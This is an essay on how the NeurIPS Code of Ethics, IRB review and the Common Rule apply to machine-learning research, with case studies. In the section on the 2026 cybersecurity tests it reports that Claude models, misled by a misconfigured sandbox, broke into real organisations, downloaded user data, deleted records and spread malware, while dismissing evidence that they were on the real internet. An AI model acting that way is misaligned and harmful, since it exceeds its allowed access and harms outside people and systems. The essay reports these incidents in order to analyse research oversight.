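# Ethics review without human subjects: what the NeurIPS Code of Ethics and similar codes can and cannot govern in machine-learning research

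## How machine-learning conferences came to review ethics

Researchers submitting a paper to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, must state whether their research conforms "in every respect" with the conference's Code of Ethics. They justify their answer in a sentence or two. Some justify a yes by listing what the project did not involve. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on language models as aids to peer review, answers yes on the grounds that the work "uses only publicly available data" and aims to improve peer review. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), on a method for training language models, also answers yes, citing the absence of human subjects, private or sensitive personal data, and deceptive data collection.

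Both statements may well be accurate, but they don't settle the question, because the code also covers the contents of public datasets, how authors release a model and the harm other people might do with it. The *ReviewGuard* declaration adds that the authors identified no negative societal impacts. In their answer to the next question on the form, however, they name two potential negative uses: people could game the system by farming citations, and users could rely too heavily on automated scores.

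Declarations like these matter because many such projects get no other ethics review. Universities have boards that review research, but their purpose is to protect participants.

### What an institutional review board is for

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee at a university or other institution that must approve most human-subjects research before it starts. The American system grew out of the scandal over the Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee, in which government doctors left Black men untreated for decades to observe the disease. CDC's *Effects on Research* describes the changes that followed. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and the federal health department (HHS) began to require informed consent and IRB review for the human studies it supported. The Belmont Report of 1979 then named three principles for research on people: respect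 for persons, beneficence and justice. Those principles remain the basis of HHS regulations, according to the department's *Belmont Report 25th Anniversary*, and in 1991 other departments adopted the same core rules, known as the Common Rule.

IRB review is designed around a participant whom the study might hurt and who can agree or refuse to take part. The federal definition of a human subject is, roughly, a living person whom researchers study by interacting with them or by using identifiable private information about them. Research on an algorithm usually involves no such person. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that IRBs such as those at Stanford, their own university, treat such work as outside their remit and therefore do not review most AI research.

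Sending every machine-learning paper to an IRB would not get its later effects on society reviewed either. Bernstein and colleagues quote the federal instruction that a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. A board that did review a paper on voice cloning, for example, would ask about the people who lent their voices but would have to set aside the people a fraudster might later deceive.

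### A code of ethics and a code of conduct

A conference's code of ethics sets out the practices that organisers expect in submitted research. The NeurIPS code covers harm during the research, the work's consequences for society, and measures that authors can take to limit both. It does not exempt projects without human participants, and its rules on data apply to both public and internal datasets.

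The *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Code of Conduct* prohibits harassment, bullying and discrimination at the NeurIPS conference, as well as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in submissions. Organisers can warn offenders, expel them without a refund or bar them from later meetings. A researcher who is courteous and reports results honestly complies with this code, but will usually have breached the NeurIPS Code of Ethics if the results come from a dataset that its creators have withdrawn.

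Some people confuse the Code of Ethics with the code of conduct. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answers the question about the Code of Ethics by affirming that its authors and their research conform to the "code of conduct". The paper is mostly theoretical, so the mistake probably had no consequences. The organisers have blurred the distinction too. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that that year's review form wrongly listed plagiarism as an example of an ethical issue, so reviewers sent plagiarism cases to ethics specialists who had no remit for them.

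### From a proposal to a requirement, 2018 to 2020

Conferences in some other parts of computer science reviewed ethics before machine-learning conferences did. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes several conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, that required IRB approval for research on users or their data and reserved the right to judge the ethics again themselves. In 2015 one of them, SIGCOMM, considered an article by researchers who had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the committee published the article with its own statement at the top noting the controversy. These reviews still focused on what a study did to people while it was under way.

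The best-known proposal that reviewers should also consider later consequences came in 2018, in a blog post by members of the ACM's Future of Computing Academy, since reissued as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They argued that computing researchers habitually advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, as if medical researchers wrote up a treatment and ignored its side effects. They proposed that reviewers use their existing power to insist that every paper and grant proposal consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", with evidence for each. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had already drawn significant media coverage.

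Hecht and colleagues argued that authors could discuss possible harms even though nobody can foresee all the uses of a technique. They pointed out that authors already make predictions whenever they claim a benefit, so the field already accepts that uncertainty. They also thought many harms were fairly predictable, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs. They expected some authors to write boilerplate, but thought this was better than not discussing harms at all.

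The original proposal was a scheme for disclosure, under which reviewers would not block papers for their consequences. Even if authors and reviewers agreed that a paper would do more harm than good, the conference would still publish it. The community would instead hold a record of antisocial projects against a researcher in hiring and promotion, much as it does plagiarism.

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include a broader impact statement on the ethical aspects and future societal consequences of their work, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical. Under the same call, the conference could reject a submission, whatever its scientific quality, if its methods, applications or data reinforced unfair bias or had "a primary purpose of harm or injury".

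NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) instructed reviewers to judge whether a paper's impact statement was adequate and, in a separate question, whether the paper raised ethical concerns. Reviewers were to score the paper independently of any such concerns. If the area chair, who oversees the reviewers of a batch of papers, shared a reviewer's concern, people with expertise in both ethics and machine learning would review the paper further.

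Prunkl and colleagues, drawing on the program chairs' analysis, report that only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to the ethics advisers, 13 in all. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on the condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets, so the review affected the outcome for 11 of the 13. The conference had received more than 9,400 submissions that year, according to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), which means the advisers saw about one paper in 700. Because reviewers had flagged these papers for their ethics and the chairs had then filtered them for technical merit, the figures are weak evidence of how common ethical problems were among the rest.

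The statement divided researchers. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) quoted Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto, who predicted that the statement would "lead to trivialization of important issues". Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute and later a chair of the NeurIPS ethics review, called it a step in the right direction because results now move so quickly from papers into products. She thought researchers who left such questions to ethics specialists misunderstood their own responsibility.

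Some evidence supported Grosse's worry. Prunkl and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience applicants to register the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Most listed fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future societal impacts. In interviews, these applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

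The other weakness was that conferences review a project after the work is done, whereas an IRB reviews it before it begins. By then, an ethics adviser can ask for a better discussion or the removal of a dataset, but cannot influence the choice of project.

### Checklist and code, 2021 to 2023

The mandatory section lasted one year. In 2021 the program chairs replaced it with the paper checklist, a set of questions that authors answer about their own paper and submit with it. The checklist covered reproducibility and research practice as well as societal impact. Beygelzimer and colleagues explained that authors had asked for more guidance and for more freedom over where to discuss these topics. Authors could now discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, and they could answer no to some questions without risking rejection for it.

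The drawback was that the discussion of impact now counted towards the page limit, so authors had to divide the space between it and their results. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impact, but could not force them to do so.

NeurIPS also published its first ethics guidelines, which a committee of machine-learning researchers, AI ethicists and legal scholars drew up to cover societal impact and research practice. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that no public guidelines had previously set out which practices or outcomes counted as ethically relevant. Researchers who submitted papers in 2020 had therefore written their impact statements with little guidance beyond a few sentences in the call for papers.

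In their retrospective, Bengio, Raji and colleagues wrote that ethics review at this early stage was meant to be "educational, not prohibitive", and that its goal was to prompt reflection, not "to police submissions". The chairs therefore changed the procedure so that every flagged paper got ethics reviewers, however poor its technical prospects, reasoning that any author could learn from the comments. In 2020 the conference's communications chair had told VentureBeat that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers to be accepted, but in 2021 these reviewers could comment on papers without having the authority to reject them.

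The results fit the declared aim. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, and all eight eventually appeared at the conference. They rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final deadline. Many more papers received an ethics review than in 2020, and fewer were rejected because of one.

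In 2022 the organisers released a first draft of a code of ethics and a list of deprecated datasets, which their creators have withdrawn or asked others to stop using. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) repeated that the reviews were not punitive. They also explained that the conference had not made IRB approval a general requirement because access to such boards varies too much between countries. They reported that participants were still asking whether ethical problems alone could lead to the rejection of a technically sound paper. Under the 2020 call, they already could, so either participants had not heard of the rule or two years of talk about education had made them doubt it.

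On 20 April, NeurIPS (2023) announced that it had adopted the Code of Ethics. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, the committee's chairs, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, called it an initial version that would change with the field. Reviewers could now flag a paper specifically for failing to comply with the code, and in that first year they flagged 53 main-track papers for this reason, according to NeurIPS (2023). Hecht and colleagues had warned in their 2018 proposal that researchers can no longer simply assume their work will do the world more good than harm, and NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) repeats that warning nearly word for word.

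### Who acts in 2026

Authors and reviewers now work with three instruments: the code, the checklist and ethics review.

The NeurIPS code of ethics sets expectations for authors, program committee members and organisers. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to refuse presentation to work that violates the code and to investigate compliance at any time, including after publication.

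Only authors fill in the checklist, which is compulsory and includes the question about the code, so they certify their own compliance. Reviewers may use the answers as an aid, and the handbook advises them to reward authors who are frank about limitations and possible harms.

Ethics review involves the most people. Ethics reviewers, whom the conference recruits separately, usually see a paper only after an ordinary reviewer or an area chair flags it. They comment on the risks and recommend changes. The authors can respond, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account. Ethics reviewers still cannot reject a paper, though the program chairs can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, which is close to what the chairs said in 2021. It also states in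 the call that ordinary reviewers should read every submission with the code in mind.

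## Deciding whether a project has human subjects

Most authors who complete the NeurIPS checklist have no participants to report. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) found that roughly 9% of papers at recent meetings of NeurIPS and AAAI, another large AI conference, reported collecting original data from people. Fewer than a quarter of those papers confirmed independent ethical review, informed consent or similar measures. Some authors may have had approval and not mentioned it, so the figure is better evidence of what authors report than of what they do. But readers can't tell those authors from others who never asked whether they needed approval.

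The federal definition of a human subject differs from everyday usage. It can include a patient who never meets the researcher reading their medical record, and it may exclude a software developer who spends a week cleaning up after an experiment.

### The test in the Common Rule

The first step is to check whether the Common Rule applies. The rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that tests its own model with its own money is therefore usually outside the rule, whoever takes part.

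The next step is to decide whether the project is research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to produce or contribute to generalizable knowledge. The rule excludes journalism, oral history, public health surveillance and criminal investigation. Work written up for a machine-learning conference nearly always meets the definition.

Data that developers collect only to train or check an algorithm are a harder case, since one can argue that the result is a tool and not generalizable knowledge. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel that advised the US health secretary, accepted this argument only if the developers will apply the algorithm only to the original dataset (*IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, 2022). If they intend it for a wider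 population or for future data, the committee wanted the same degree of oversight as for a new diagnostic test.

In a research project, a living person is a human subject if researchers obtain information about that person through intervention or interaction and then use, study or analyse it. Interaction means communication or interpersonal contact between the investigator and the subject. Intervention includes physical procedures such as drawing blood, but also "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. An online experiment that changes what people see on a website can therefore count as intervention, even if no researcher writes to them.

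A project that involves no contact with people can still have human subjects if it uses identifiable private information. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. It is also private if they gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. The definition covers researchers who obtain, use, study, analyse or generate such information. The 2018 revision added "generates", which SACHRP welcomed because combining two datasets can identify people whom neither dataset identifies alone.

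The question of exemption arises only if a project has human subjects. Section 46.104(d) lists eight exempt categories. The fourth matters most for machine learning and covers secondary research, which reuses information collected for some other purpose. This research is exempt if the identifiable private information it uses is "publicly available". The exemption has no further conditions, so researchers can keep the names, don't need consent and don't have to show that the people would come to no harm.

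The conditions are stricter for researchers who question people directly. A survey is exempt only if the researchers record answers without identifiers, or if disclosure would not reasonably put respondents at legal risk or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation, or if a board carries out a limited review. Secondary research on data that aren't public can also be exempt if the researchers record the information without identifiers, don't contact the people and don't try to re-identify them.

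The exemption for public information is slightly paradoxical, since private information includes what people reasonably expect will not become public. The victims of a database leak expected privacy, but anyone can now download their records. On its face, the exemption covers leaked data, although a board might well refuse to apply it.

### Exempt research still has subjects

An author who writes that a study didn't need IRB approval might mean either that it had no human subjects or that it was exempt. A comparison of two sorting algorithms has no human subjects, so the Common Rule doesn't apply. A study that links named people's private details across two public sources does have human subjects, but it is exempt from most of the rule's requirements.

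Researchers who rely on the exemption for data without identifiers lose it if they later decide to message anyone in the dataset. They may then need a board's approval before they send anything.

It also affects who makes the decision. Fresno State's *45 CFR 46 Revised Common Rule Subpart A Exempt Categories* requires researchers at the university to enter all their research, exempt or not, into its review system. They can't exempt their own projects. The chair of a departmental committee may be able to clear an exempt project alone, but a project with external funding goes to the university-wide committee. A conference reviewer who sees "not applicable" on a form might reasonably ask whether someone other than the authors made that judgement, and what the authors had told that person.

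### The clause on long-range effects

Section 46.111(a)(2) requires a board to find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. Under the same section, the board should disregard the long-range effects of applying that knowledge. The only example the section gives is an effect on public policy.

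The clause limits which risks a board may consider, but no similar clause limits the benefits. A board can therefore count the importance of a study's knowledge in its favor while ignoring the harm that other people might do with that knowledge. SACHRP objected to this asymmetry because both the benefits and the harms of AI research may fall on society as a whole.

The clause is also limited to the effects of *applying knowledge*. If a running experiment damages a stranger's computer, the damage is a direct effect of the research, and the clause is no reason for a board to disregard it.

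The restriction has decent reasons behind it. The public-policy example suggests the drafters feared that a board might block a study because its members disliked the likely political conclusions. Without the restriction, boards would also have to guess about uses that might be years away, in fields their members don't know. But the clause suits a drug trial, where the main dangers are to the participants, much better than a paper on face recognition, where most of the dangers come later and affect other people.

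According to SACHRP, most boards would also take the clause on long-range effects to exclude from review any harm to groups from profiling or from reinforcing existing bias. The clause applies only to the board, however, and under section 46.112 other university officials may turn down a project that the board has approved.

### SACHRP's advice on public data

In advice approved in October 2022, SACHRP concluded that the exemptions for public and de-identified data could cover much AI research, and that researchers were using exemptions that were not written with large-scale data analysis in mind. One of its examples was social media posts, which count as "publicly available" even though people might not have posted them had they known of the later use. The committee therefore described much AI research as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people in the data.

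The July 2022 version of the committee's advice, which is still on the HHS website, was blunter and called the use of the exemption for social media posts "particularly problematic". By October the committee had replaced that phrase with a description of the possible harms. Both versions say that the current approach is "not necessarily wrong", and it has some merit. A researcher who reads an open web page learns nothing that another visitor couldn't, and boards would struggle to review every project that uses web text. But the first of these arguments doesn't cover a researcher who collects millions of posts, links them to other records and infers things that the writers never disclosed.

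More review wouldn't necessarily give people in datasets much protection either. SACHRP expected that the few AI data projects that needed review would usually count as minimal risk, would qualify for a faster procedure and would very likely get a waiver of consent. It therefore asked for changes to the definitions. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years, and the committee said this was overdue. It also asked the health secretary for a more nuanced definition of public and private.

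These were recommendations without legal force, and the committee was terminated on 31 March 2025, according to its HHS page.

Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement, which applies at institutions that receive money from the country's three federal research agencies, waives ethics review for publicly accessible information if the people concerned have no reasonable expectation of privacy, or if the law both opens the information to the public and protects it. Its guidance mentions internet chat rooms and self-help groups with restricted membership as places where contributors expect more privacy. The American rule also considers people's expectations when determining whether information is private, but its exemption for publicly available information applies regardless of them. A researcher in Toronto who scrapes a bereavement group therefore has to consider what its members expected, while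 one in Boston may only need to show that the page was open to anyone. Posts on an open, general-interest forum could still be exempt from review in both countries.

### Five projects

A researcher who benchmarks a public model by sending it questions and scoring the answers obtains no information about a living person, so the project has no human subjects and needs no exemption. If the researcher also recruits people to answer the same questions for comparison, and studies how they perform, those people are subjects. The project may also involve human subjects if the test questions come from logs of real users' conversations, since these may contain identifiable private information. A benchmark that measures how readily a model reveals personal details from its training data may involve human subjects too, because a successful test may obtain the kind of information that the definition covers.

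*Scraping forum posts.* A researcher who copies posts from an open forum without writing there doesn't interact with anyone. Contributors can hardly expect that nobody is reading, so the researcher can argue that the posts aren't private and that the project has no human subjects. A board might disagree, perhaps because people on the forum discuss their health under names their friends would recognise. It would then probably find the project exempt because the posts are publicly available, so the project would probably avoid board review either way.

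Posts in a forum where moderators approve each member aren't obviously public. A researcher could still use the exemption for data recorded without identifiers, but deleting usernames may not be enough to qualify, since anyone with access to the forum can search for a quoted sentence and find who wrote it.

Suppose researchers train a classifier to guess people's politics or sexual orientation from pictures those people have posted publicly. SACHRP considered a similar case, using face images scraped from websites. It didn't want researchers to have to decide whether the pictures are "about" the individuals when the study concerns faces in general, and it thought the drafters of the rule had never intended such a test.

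The photographs are probably public, but the person may have told nobody about the inferred trait. If the inference is right and the researchers know who is in the picture, they have arguably generated identifiable private information. It's unclear whether the exemption extends that far, because it covers the reuse of publicly available information and the inference is not publicly available. A cautious researcher would ask the board. If the board reviewed the project, it would consider the people in the photographs but, on the common reading of the long-range clause, not the people somebody might later use the classifier on.

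*Paying annotators.* Researchers communicate with the people they pay to label data, so whether these annotators are human subjects depends on whether the researchers obtain information *about* them. If annotators mark which pictures contain a bicycle, the information is about the pictures, and on a natural reading of the rule the annotators are workers, not subjects. They become subjects if the study compares how men and women label insults, or measures how disturbing material affects the people who label it. The case is less clear when annotators are asked which of two chatbot answers they prefer, since each response records an opinion but the researchers may have no interest in whose it is. If the annotators are subjects, the study may still be exempt as a survey or as a brief, harmless intervention they agreed to beforehand.

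*Releasing an agent into an online community.* An AI system posts messages and the researchers record how people respond. The researchers are changing these people's environment for research purposes and collecting information about them, so the people are human subjects even if the AI system writes every message. An exemption is unlikely. The exemption for harmless interventions requires adults who have agreed in advance to take part, and if the researchers deceive them, such as by passing the agent off as a person, they must also have agreed to be misled. The exemption for observing public behaviour doesn't obviously cover researchers who change the behaviour they observe. Of the five projects, this one most clearly needs a board's approval before it starts.

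### The Linux kernel patches

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota were studying whether someone could slip security flaws into open-source software by disguising them as minor improvements. They sent proposed changes, known as patches, to the volunteers and employees who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Three of the patches contained bugs. The maintainers didn't know they were part of a study and hadn't consented to it.

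The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the resulting paper. IEEE S&P (2021) reports that the reviews put it in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member's review briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. After the authors posted the abstract on Twitter that November, several people objected that the study had experimented on human beings. The program chairs asked the authors to consult their university's IRB. It decided that the work was not human-subjects research, and the chairs kept the paper.

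The matter came up again in April 2021, when another project by the same group caused a public row. The whole program committee looked into the paper and found that the authors had given the IRB too little detail about the experiment. Its members still couldn't agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but they had "no doubt" that the study had violated the autonomy of "secondary stakeholders", people whom research affects without studying them directly. The committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. The authors withdrew the paper before the chairs could hold a planned vote on retracting it.

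The kernel developers accepted none of the buggy patches, so the flaws never reached users, but the study took up the developers' time and damaged their trust. According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reviewed all the known earlier contributions by the paper's authors that the kernel project had accepted. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department apologised for the extra work caused by its "inappropriately designed" project.

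Under the Common Rule, the case for treating the maintainers as subjects looks fairly strong. The researchers communicated with them, and whether a maintainer spots a planted bug is information about how that person works. The counterargument is that the study was about a review process, not the individuals who carried it out. An IRB that heard mostly about the software could easily accept that argument.

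The program chairs later called it a mistake to have sought the IRB's decision only after acceptance. They also concluded that such a decision isn't always enough to show that a paper is ethical, partly because many boards know little about issues such as the disclosure of security flaws. The conference planned to have its own ethics committee from 2022. The committee would be able to reject a paper whatever its technical merit, and would also consider papers that already had IRB approval.

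### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

The Minnesota researchers knew that their experiment involved other people, but in 2026 AI companies found that tests they had meant to run in isolation had affected outsiders. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September its follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident, from January.

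All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, and used what it collected there to get further into that company's infrastructure. Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations in July and reached two, neither of which had noticed.

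The Common Rule probably didn't apply, since these were a private company's tests of its own products. If a university had run them on a federal grant and sent the plan to its IRB, the board would have read about a fictional company on a sealed network and could reasonably have concluded that there were no human subjects. Once the model had downloaded user data, one could argue that the researchers had obtained identifiable private information, but by then the harm had happened. The Minnesota board could have asked more questions about the people who would receive the patches, whereas a board reading this plan would have had no indication that anyone outside the tests would be affected.

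Technical precautions would have helped more. Anthropic lists several that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. It first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but revised this in the September assessment after finding that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued the task recklessly. If a system can behave like this, a reviewer can't rely on the plan alone to determine who will be affected.

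SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) uses "non-subjects" for living people whom research exposes to risk but who don't meet the definition of a human subject. It notes that federal regulations barely address them, although codes elsewhere, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the Canadian policy, refer to duties towards them. It recommends that IRBs try to reduce risks to non-subjects when these are more than minimal. But this applies to boards already reviewing a study with human subjects. If a project has none, no board reviews it, and the recommendation doesn't protect its non-subjects. For research on data that identify nobody, SACHRP assigns responsibility for group harms to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, among others. Conference organisers have a similar role in machine learning.

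### The NeurIPS clauses on participants

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics has two clauses on research participants. The first requires appropriate compensation for all participants, and at least the minimum hourly rate where they work for crowdworkers and contractors. The second requires authors to follow their institution's procedures, such as IRB review, if human participants interact directly with the researchers or with "a technical system". If no formal process exists, authors can arrange an equivalent informal one, for instance with peers or an internal ethics group.

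The table compares the likely results for the five projects. It assumes for the Common Rule column that the work has federal support.

| Project | Common Rule | NeurIPS clauses on participants |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking a public model | No human subjects | Don't apply |
| Scraping posts from an open forum | No human subjects, or exempt | Don't apply, though the code's rules on datasets do |
| Inferring traits from public photographs | Probably human subjects; exemption unclear | Don't apply, though the code's rules on datasets do |
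| Paying annotators | Depends on whether the study is about them | Minimum pay applies in every case; institutional review may also apply |
| Releasing an agent into an online community | Human subjects; exemption unlikely | Apply, because a technical system interacts with people |

The NeurIPS wording is broader than the federal definition in some useful ways. It applies no matter who funds the work, so it covers company laboratories. It also removes any doubt about whether an agent's messages count as interaction, and it entitles annotators to a minimum wage whether or not they are research subjects.

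The code is much less demanding about the review itself, though. Under the Common Rule, a board needs at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are non-scientific, and nobody with a conflict of interest may take part in reviewing a project. The NeurIPS clause has no such requirements for an informal review, so two colleagues could arguably be enough. This flexibility is reasonable because many researchers have no board to go to. But a conference reviewer can learn little from an author's statement that an informal review took place unless the author also says who carried it out and what they saw.

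The clause would probably not have stopped the Linux study. Because the researchers were interacting directly with people, it would have required them to follow their university's procedures, but the university's IRB had decided that the work wasn't human-subjects research. The clause also doesn't fit the 2026 incidents well, because the people whose data and systems the models reached were never participants. In both cases, protection would have had to come from the code's provisions on security and foreseeable harm.

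## What the code asks of a paper with no human subjects

An author who has established that a project has no human subjects can usually set aside the two clauses on research participants in the current NeurIPS Code of Ethics. The 20 that remain include five on data, eight on societal impact and seven on measures to limit harm. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook reprints all 22 clauses with small changes of wording. For example, the surveillance clause now names gender, race and sexuality. The clauses on research participants sometimes still matter, because authors who use crowdworkers must pay them the minimum wage even when the project has no human subjects.

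The data clauses cover privacy, consent, withdrawn datasets, licences and how well a dataset represents its intended population. The societal impact clauses cover safety, security, discrimination, bias, surveillance, deception, harassment, the environment and human rights. The last seven clauses cover documentation, licences for released materials, secure storage, release strategy, outside access to research materials, reproducibility and compliance with the law.

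How many of the code's provisions matter depends on the project. Suppose a team proves a new bound on how quickly an optimisation method converges and runs no experiments. The team has no dataset to check or model to release, but it should still consider whether anyone could use the result to injure people or discriminate against them, which may take a minute. It should also give others enough information to reproduce the result, which the proof already does.

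A second team fine-tunes a public language model on a public collection of political fundraising emails to write more persuasive appeals, and plans to release the model. This project has no human subjects either, but the team should limit the exposure of personal details in the emails, confirm that the collection is still available for use, comply with its licence and assess how representative the emails are. The team should also say whether the model could help people commit fraud or influence political processes. If the risk of misuse is high, it should release the model only with safeguards.

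In *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022) divide the field's ethical problems into failures of research integrity, harms from the research process and consequences of later use. They find responsibility for later use less clear because it involves other people and a lot of uncertainty. The wording of the NeurIPS code is likewise firmest on matters that authors control, such as wages and licences, and mostly looser on what other people might do with the work.

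### How binding the clauses are

The table sorts the clauses by how strongly they are worded. Safety, security and human rights each appear twice because each combines a firmer instruction with a looser one.

| Force | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Outright bar | Safety (research whose primary goal is more lethal weapons); human rights (circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity) |
| "Must" or "required" | Fair wages; human participants; dataset licences |
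| "Should" take or avoid some action | Privacy; consent; deprecated datasets; representative evaluation; surveillance; documentation; licences for released data and models; secure storage; responsible release; reproducibility; security (protective steps, if there is a risk) |
| "Should communicate" possible misuse | Deception and harassment |
| "Should consider" | Safety; security; discrimination; environment; bias and fairness |
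| "Strongly discourage" | Human rights (work that could deny people their rights) |
| Other wording | Access to research artifacts ("it is important"); legal compliance ("ensure adequate awareness") |

When a paper has no human subjects, the participant clauses don't apply, and the clause on dataset licences is the only remaining one with "must" as its main instruction. The preamble refers to practices that authors and committee members "must" adopt, which suggests that every clause is compulsory. Yet NeurIPS introduces the seven mitigation measures with the words "We propose". It is therefore unclear whether an author who releases a model without a licence has broken a rule or declined a suggestion. The 2026 review form supports the second reading, because it lets reviewers flag major concerns about participants, data and societal impact but has no separate category for the mitigation measures.

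Clauses with the same verb also differ in how easily anyone could show a breach. Authors should not use a dataset that its creator has taken down, except to audit or criticise it, and a reviewer can often check whether they have used one. Authors who build a dataset from real people's data should ask for consent or explain why they couldn't, so even a thin explanation arguably satisfies the clause.

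The two outright prohibitions are harder to apply than they look. A paper on tracking small, fast objects in drone footage might be very useful to a weapons maker, but its authors can plausibly describe its primary goal as better tracking, so the weapons prohibition will mainly affect authors who state a military aim.

The bar on illegal activity is too broad to apply literally. It doesn't mention intent or degree, or specify whose law counts. A study of how people choose passwords could help someone break into email accounts, and a tool for evading state censorship may be illegal in the countries where people need it. Other clauses imply that NeurIPS accepts some work of this sort. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, and authors who couldn't comply with a law for human-rights reasons must supply additional information. The program chairs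 therefore have to decide which illegal uses matter, and the code gives them no test for doing so.

### What it takes to breach a duty to consider

Five clauses are instructions to consider something. Under the discrimination clause, for instance, researchers should consider whether people could use their technology to discriminate, exclude or otherwise do harm. On a literal reading, a researcher breaches this clause only by never thinking about the question, which a reviewer can't observe. A researcher who spent an afternoon on it and found nothing worth reporting may submit the same paper as one who spent no time on it.

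The clause also doesn't specify how long researchers should deliberate, whom they should consult or what they should do with their conclusions. A researcher who concludes that landlords will mostly use a tool to turn away minority tenants, and publishes it anyway, has still complied with the clause.

Under a general sentence above the eight societal clauses, authors should communicate the "known or anticipated consequences" of their research. This closes part of the gap, since the researcher who foresaw the discriminating landlords should disclose that risk. But it also slightly rewards a lack of curiosity, because authors who look less hard for consequences will anticipate fewer and have less to disclose.

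Two of the five clauses call for action as well as reflection. Researchers who find that their work could open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents should take concrete steps to recommend or implement protections. Under the bias clause, they should inspect models and datasets. Both activities can leave evidence in a paper, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for it.

The 2026 NeurIPS handbook gives two examples of ethics concerns clear enough that a reviewer needn't consult a specialist. One is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, and the other is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method, meaning that the method could be used for harm as well as good. In the second case, the reviewer can choose to ask for a revision or recommend rejection, as with any other fixable flaw.

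This means authors have to write something down as well as consider the issues, and a reviewer can check what they wrote. Unaddressed ethical considerations can also affect a paper's score. The two highest scores are for papers that have none, and the description of the lowest score lists them as a possible reason for giving it. A reviewer can therefore mark a paper down without showing that its authors broke the code.

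It is hard to decide which papers need the discussion. Most machine-learning methods have some harmful use, so reviewers could fault almost every paper or almost none, depending on how strict they are. Authors accused of ignoring a risk can reply that they considered it and judged it too remote to mention, which is hard to disprove. If they lose the argument, they can usually fix the problem by adding a paragraph, without changing the method, the data or the release.

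### Who and what the code covers

The code binds authors, reviewers and organisers only in connection with research submitted to NeurIPS, so it has no authority over a project until someone submits a paper about it. It then also covers earlier conduct, including the wages authors paid and the consent they sought months before. Any investigation after publication concerns only the contributors' conduct, and NeurIPS has no power over people who later use the work.

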